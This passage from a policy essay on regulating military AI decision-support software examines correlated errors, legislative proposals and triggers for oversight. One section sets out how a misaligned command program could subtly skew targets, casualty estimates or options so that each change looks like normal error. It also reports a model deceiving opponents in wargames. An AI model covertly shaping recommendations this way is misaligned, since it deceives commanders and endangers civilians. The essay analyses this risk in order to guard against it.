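| Typical campaign | About 11 to 29 mistakes | No mistakes |
| Chance of more than 40 mistakes | Less than 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 50 |
| Worst plausible campaign | About 40 mistakes | 1,000 mistakes |

The second program would also look better in most trials. In 98 percent of test campaigns it would make no mistakes, while the first would make about 20.

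Real faults usually fall somewhere between these two cases. A program might handle most sites well but misjudge every school in a former barracks. Statisticians describe how far errors occur together with a correlation, *ρ*, which is 0 when they are independent and 1 when they all happen at once. For *n* recommendations with an error rate of *p*, the variance in the number of mistakes is:

*np*(1 − *p*) × [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]

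The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, measures how far campaigns typically differ from the average. In this example it is 4.4 mistakes when the errors are independent and 140 when they all occur together. Even a correlation of 0.01 raises it from 4.4 to almost 15. When a program makes thousands of recommendations, a slight tendency for errors to occur together therefore makes the number of mistakes vary much more between campaigns.

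A single good check will reveal a fault that spoils everything, but the check has to use a source that the fault has not affected, and it has to happen quickly. At the pace of American strikes on the first day of the war with Iran, a fault that took an hour to notice could affect about 42 targets.

Weapons can share faults too. The machines in the board's proposed swarms would ideally share one standard design and follow the same simple rules. If one misread a signal, the others probably would as well. The board also admitted that it is difficult to predict a swarm's behavior from the rules each machine follows. Human analysts who all rely on one outdated database will also make the same mistake, even without any AI.

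Weapons software can have shared faults too, but faults in command software can spread further. A fault in a missile's software affects only that type of missile, and a force can stop firing it and use another. A fault in a target list can affect strikes by missiles, drones and crewed aircraft. If the command software has replaced several older systems, as Maven has, staff may have nothing to fall back on.

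### A misaligned adviser and a misaligned weapon

A misaligned system pursues goals other than those its operators intend. There is a serious argument that such a system could gain more from a role in command than from control of a weapon. Nobody appears to have tested this directly, so the argument depends on what each kind of system can do.

The first reason is that command software can do harm more widely and for longer than a single weapon can. A misaligned missile can do harm once, within its range, and an armed drone can keep doing harm until it runs out of fuel or ammunition. A program that ranks targets for a regional command influences every unit that uses the list, possibly for months.

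Command software influences what commanders see. Rosen and Anderson-Samways write that these systems "structure the decision space before the human enters it". A misaligned program could leave out a plan for a ceasefire, move a doubtful target up the list or lower an estimate of deaths by a few. The officer would see nothing unusual on the screen. Each change would look like a normal error, so investigators would need a long record of recommendations to find a pattern.

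The type of AI also matters. The software that recognises targets in a weapon is usually narrow, while the language models that draft plans can reason about what other people expect. In Payne's games, Claude's actions matched its public signals 84 percent of the time at low levels of escalation, but at higher levels they went beyond its signals 60 to 70 percent of the time. Claude was misleading an opponent in a game that rewarded this, so the result is evidence that such a model can deceive, but not that it would deceive a commander who was using it.

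An advisory program, however, cannot fire anything itself. People have to accept its advice, and any of them may notice that something is wrong. Commanders also have other sources of information, such as pilots' reports and allied intelligence. Lawyers can object to a strike, and crews can refuse to carry it out. None of these checks apply to an autonomous weapon once someone has activated it.

Erskine and Miller worry less about AI escaping human control than about leaders handing over responsibility to software they trust too much. But those leaders would also have to catch misaligned software, so their excess trust makes misalignment more dangerous.

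Each safeguard also depends on how a headquarters is organised. Rival sources help only if staff look at them outside the program, which they may stop doing when one map combines everything. People down the chain can refuse an order when an aircraft has a crew, but not when a drone takes its orders straight from the network. If software agents gain the authority to send those orders, a command program will be able to act directly.

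The argument that command software is more dangerous than a weapon is therefore strongest for slow, widespread harm, but a weapon is still the greater danger when the harm is sudden and local. A misaligned system could probably do less harm as an isolated planner whose work several people check than as an armed drone. It could do much more if it supplied the shared map, ranked the targets and assigned the drones.

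## How could command software be held to comparable rules?

Some reformers want to extend Directive 3000.09 to command software because it already contains many of the testing and review requirements that such software isn't subject to. Others want Congress to set minimum standards, or want countries to negotiate rules.

Three imaginary programs help show what each proposal would change. A target recommender ranks buildings for attack. An air-tasking planner matches aircraft to targets that people have already chosen, then drafts the day's orders. A supply forecaster estimates the fuel, ammunition and spare parts that units will need. All three run on headquarters servers and only give advice.

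### Rewriting the directive

Rosen and Anderson-Samways would add decision-support systems to the directive, with four duties:

- The chain of command names one person as accountable for each engagement in which AI generated the target or recommended lethal force.
- People carefully review every AI-generated target at each stage of the targeting cycle.
- The force keeps logs and a readable record of the software's reasoning.
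- Lawyers review the software as a "means or method of warfare", which would settle the disputed Article 36 question for American forces.

The target recommender would be subject to all four. The proposal would also cover the planner, because the planner gives commanders ranked courses of action, but there would be no AI-generated targets to review. The proposal probably wouldn't cover the supply forecaster.

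Logs would help investigators reconstruct a strike like the one on Minab. Repeated review would help less if every reviewer saw the same outdated record. Rosen and Anderson-Samways also want the Pentagon to pay for more testing before its common assessment framework is due in 2027. Some of that testing would take place on simulated "military ranges", where testers could see how the software behaves under time pressure or in a crisis that might escalate.

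A smaller change would be to update the directive's definitions. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues that they need only an update. However, redefining autonomy would not extend the directive to any of the three programs, because it excludes systems that aren't weapons. To cover these programs, an update would have to change what counts as a weapon system.

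One option, from CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, is to treat the whole kill chain as a weapon system. The recommender and the planner would then need the same testing, training and legal review as a missile battery's fire-control computer. This solution is simple, but a kill chain has no obvious boundary. It could include satellites, radio networks and several headquarters, so reviewers would have to decide which parts they were approving.

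### Five seconds to decide

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous system uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule if they notified Congress, and defensive systems that must act without delay would be exempt. The group cites research, including a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars, suggesting that people need about three seconds to gain even a minimal grasp of a situation and that their understanding keeps improving until about seven seconds.

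None of the three programs would be covered, because none engages a target. The group calls Maven a "non-lethal application with lethal implications". Even if Congress extended the rule to target recommendations, it would change little. The Israeli officer who described spending 20 seconds on each Lavender target took four times the five-second minimum. At five seconds each, one person would need 83 minutes to review the 1,000 targets that American forces struck on the first day of the war with Iran.

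The group acknowledges that time alone does not guarantee oversight, and one of its examples shows why. After a Patriot battery shot down the British Tornado in 2003, the US Army kept launchers on standby so that they could not fire until a person took a deliberate step. In a second friendly-fire incident, an officer ordered the launchers to ready status as a preparation, which automatically triggered an engagement. The officer had either forgotten or never known that this would happen.

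The group's other proposal would do more to regulate command software. Before winning a contract, a supplier would have to show that its AI met standards for robustness, oversight, verification, explainability and privacy. A "model card" would list the training data and its gaps, the conditions in which testers had validated the system, its known failures and the uses for which it was unsuitable. Taken literally, the proposal would apply to all three programs.

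Maven's history suggests such a card would be useful. Its image-recognition software initially had representative training data only from the Middle East and Afghanistan. When Russia invaded Ukraine and Americans tried to use Maven to monitor refugees, it performed so poorly that they had to collect satellite images of Ukraine and add them to the training data. A card stating where the software had worked would have warned them beforehand. But it would not have revealed the outdated record at Minab, because that error was in the military's own targeting database.

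### The bills in Congress

The broadest American proposal is section 1513 of the House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, in a subcommittee text from May 2026. It would give the Pentagon a year to revise Directive 3000.09 and related policies so that they cover AI intended to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force, including software for operational planning, target development and choosing weapons.

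The Pentagon would sort systems by mission, autonomy, human involvement and the consequences of their use. It would then set requirements for approval, testing, training and record-keeping for each category. Until the end of 2032, it would report to Congress twice a year on which systems it had approved, restricted or suspended.

The target recommender and the planner would clearly be covered. The forecaster would be covered only if its makers intended it to influence decisions about force. A program that orders spare tyres would not be covered, but one that calculates how many missiles commanders can fire next week might be.

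In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, said the provision would be a "big change". He said conventional planning brings together people with different expertise, who check one another's work. Software may consider the same factors, but it is very hard to see how it reached its answer.

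Still, Congress would leave the actual requirements to the Pentagon, which could satisfy section 1513 with light ones. The section also would not require current programs to stop while officials wrote the new policy. Section 1501 would create a department-wide system for reporting and analysing AI incidents, which could help identify faults that no single headquarters sees often enough to recognise.

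Senate proposals focus more on weapons. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to keep people in authority over lethal force. According to Arms Control Today, the Senate committee's draft requires designs that let commanders exercise that responsibility, along with the "appropriate levels of human judgment" already in the directive. This wording would put a useful principle into law but give testers little to measure. Another Senate bill, S. 4784, would require testing and human-oversight rules before forces prototype or field AI in weapons, according to the tracking site PolicyRisk.

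The U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, which Adam Schiff introduced on 8 June, mentions AI that recommends "targets or courses of action", which describes the recommender and the planner. But its duties apply only when the AI is part of an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon system. The bill does not define "weapon system", so it might require nothing of either program. If the two programs did count as part of one, a designated commander would be accountable, the system would record how it selected targets, and operators would receive prompt feedback on the quality of its data. Senior officials would also have to approve the system before development and again before fielding.

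An amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026) in June listed AI that recommends targets without meaningful human control among the risks of military AI.

Schiff's bill went to the Senate Armed Services Committee. The annual defence bill was still unfinished in October, when the Center for American Progress urged Congress to add safeguards to it. The watchdog POGO has described the defence bill as "almost done", but in early December it was unclear whether the final act would include section 1513.

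### Talks and a moratorium

Blanchard and Bruun recommend that states consider separate international talks on decision-support systems, apply the lessons of a decade of talks on autonomous weapons, and fund research on the questions those talks missed. None of this would immediately impose a duty on any of the three programs, but it might eventually produce one for the recommender and the planner, since their work concentrates on targeting.

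Human Rights Watch would go much further. Its proposed moratorium would suspend the recommender immediately. The forecaster could continue, but the planner would have to stop if its output became a basis for targeting decisions, for instance because it estimated civilian deaths.

States could lift the moratorium once they had met several conditions. Systems could not use unreliable data or data gathered in violation of human rights. They would have to work at a speed and scale that their users could follow, and be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. These aims are sensible, but Human Rights Watch also writes that current tests show only part of how AI systems behave. A strict reading of the conditions could therefore keep the moratorium in place indefinitely. The moratorium should at least allow software that only raises objections, such as a program that flags a school on a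 target list, because people could not use it to find more targets.

| Proposal | Target recommender | Air-tasking planner | Supply forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosen and Anderson-Samways | Named person, review of every target, logs, legal review | The same, without target-by-target review | Probably not covered |
| Kill chain defined as a weapon system | Directive's testing, training and legal review | The same | Not covered |
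| Five-second minimum | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Certification before purchase | Proof of reliability and a model card | The same | The same |
| House section 1513 | Duties set by category | Duties set by category | Covered if meant to influence decisions on force |
| Schiff's bill | Approval and records, if part of a weapon system | The same | Not covered |
| Blanchard and Bruun | Possible subject of talks | Possible subject of talks | Depends on the scope of the talks |
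| Human Rights Watch | Suspended | Suspended if a basis for targeting | Not covered |

### Objections to wider rules

Broad rules could also cover maps and spreadsheets, which influence decisions about force too. A cautious lawyer might apply a phrase as vague as "materially influence" to almost anything on an officer's screen. Rules on weapons have the same problem. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) notes that the usual definition of an autonomous weapon already includes mundane systems that have existed for decades. The Pentagon exempts many of these systems from senior review, and it could also exempt software that sorts information by a rule its user chose. That would exempt a spreadsheet that lists buildings by distance, but not a program that supplies its own score for how military each building looks.

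A more serious concern is that restrictions would be hard to loosen quickly enough as the software improved. Bill Bender, a retired Air Force general, made this point to Air & Space Forces Magazine, though he also said that AI in target planning "begs for legislative oversight". The House text addresses both speed and oversight. Section 1512 aims to put AI systems on the Pentagon's shared platforms within 30 days of their public release, and the section after it covers new controls.

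Lawfare points out that extra review under the directive is not a ban. But if a review takes six months and suppliers update the software every two months, reviewers will always be examining an old version. It would be better to hold the senior review once for each new function and run a fixed set of tests on every update. For a target recommender, one test could use buildings whose use is already known, and a computer could probably run it overnight.

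Another objection is that the law of war already requires people to verify targets and avoid excessive civilian harm. Human Rights Watch makes a strong argument from that law that a force that chooses a faster method of attack should not be able to cite lack of time as an excuse for skipping precautions. If courts and commanders accepted this, command software would need fewer new rules on pace. Naming an accountable person may also add little to commanders' existing responsibility. But the law of war sets no error rate, requires no model card and does not specify when engineers should retest. Few people would call missile testing redundant, even though missiles are subject to both the law of war and the directive.

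A state could not easily verify that a rival was following the rules. Satellites can photograph missile launchers, but a target recommender looks like any other program on a server. Many autonomous weapons are also hard to verify, since a software change can determine whether a drone needs permission to attack. This difficulty is a much stronger objection to a moratorium than to a duty to test. A state that suspends its target recommender may lose an advantage to a rival that secretly keeps one, whereas a state that tests its software gets more accurate software whatever its rivals do.

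Adding decision-support systems could also stall the UN talks on autonomous weapons, which have just reached a weak agreement to start drafting. Blanchard and Bruun warn that diplomats would then have two bad choices: cover only the few systems most like weapons, or try to cover everything and end up with superficial or very long discussions. The talks have also mostly avoided singling out AI, so they are a poor place to apply lessons from governing AI in medicine or policing.

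The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) calls the word "meaningful" in "meaningful human control" vague and contentious, and suggests "mindful" instead. If diplomats struggle to agree on what control means for a weapon, they will probably find it harder to agree on what it means for a planning program that a whole staff uses.

Separate talks would avoid most of this, but Blanchard and Bruun note that states would need time to agree on their scope and that the talks might produce rules that contradict those for weapons. A general discussion of military AI would be more flexible but would probably give little guidance on testing software that recommends targets. Separate talks seem the best of these options, provided the weapons treaty covers advisory software once it is connected to a weapon and no person has a real chance to stop an attack.

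### What should trigger a rule?

Any rule needs a trigger, a fact that determines whether it applies, and for most current rules the trigger is that the system is a weapon. This test is fairly easy to apply to a missile, and the Pentagon already has officials who know how to apply it. But it does not cover the target recommender, which can influence hundreds of strikes without being a weapon. It also gives suppliers a reason to sell the ranking software separately from the missile. Human Rights Watch adds that AI usually consists of several connected systems, so regulating it as a single weapon does not reflect how it works.

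Grading autonomy would help with only part of this problem. In *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, Horowitz and Kahn want policymakers to ask how autonomous a weapon is instead of whether it is autonomous. That would better distinguish one drone from another, but software that makes recommendations would still not count as a weapon.

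A second possible trigger is what the system does in the targeting cycle. Section 1513 uses this trigger when it lists target development and operational planning. There is a precedent in missile defence. Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions* describes a defence-bill clause that makes targeting and launch authorisation an "inherently governmental function", which only federal employees or the armed forces may perform. The clause applies to the function whatever equipment a contractor supplies. A rule of this kind would cover a recommender whether it ran on a server or a drone. But it would treat a recommender the same way in a training exercise as in a war, and officials would have to keep updating the list of functions as products like Maven add new ones.

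The remaining trigger is the severity of a possible error, which matches duties to risk better than the other two. If the recommender is wrong, a force may bomb a school. A planner's mistake could leave aircraft without fuel or escorts. The forecaster's errors usually mean delays and waste, which is why Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA* calls logistics a lower-risk use of AI. But a wrong ammunition forecast for a surrounded garrison could lead to more deaths than one bad strike.

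Someone has to estimate severity before anything has gone wrong, and officials who want a program quickly have an incentive to estimate low. They may also consider the harm from one error when they should consider the total from thousands. If each uncaught mistake by a recommender kills two people, 30 such mistakes do as much harm as a single disaster that kills 60.

Function and severity work better together, with function deciding whether a program needs special review and severity deciding how much. The recommender would get adversarial tests, new tests whenever it moved to a different region, and trials with planted errors to see whether its users noticed them. The planner would need checks on whether its plans were feasible and stayed stable when testers changed minor details. Most forecasters would need only ordinary quality control, except those that determine whether troops have enough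 ammunition or which targets a force has the resources to attack. Section 1513 comes close to this arrangement, but it lets the Pentagon sort its own systems. An independent test office would have less reason to put a favoured program in a low category.

A bill before the U.S. Congress suggests a further trigger, the behaviour of the AI model. It lists deception, evasion of safeguards and unauthorised autonomous action as causes for concern. This would be useful for language models, but it would not address an ordinary program that works as designed and ranks a school as a target because its database lists the building as a barracks.

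"At rest or in motion" would make a worse trigger than any of these. The recommender, the planner and the forecaster are all at rest, so a rule based on that category would give all three the same duties. Strict duties would burden the program that orders tyres, and light ones would let the program that ranks buildings for attack go without serious testing. The "in motion" category is also too broad, because it groups an unarmed warehouse robot with an armed drone. Engineers could also change a program's legal category by moving it from a headquarters server to an aircraft, even if it still recommended the same targets to the same officer.
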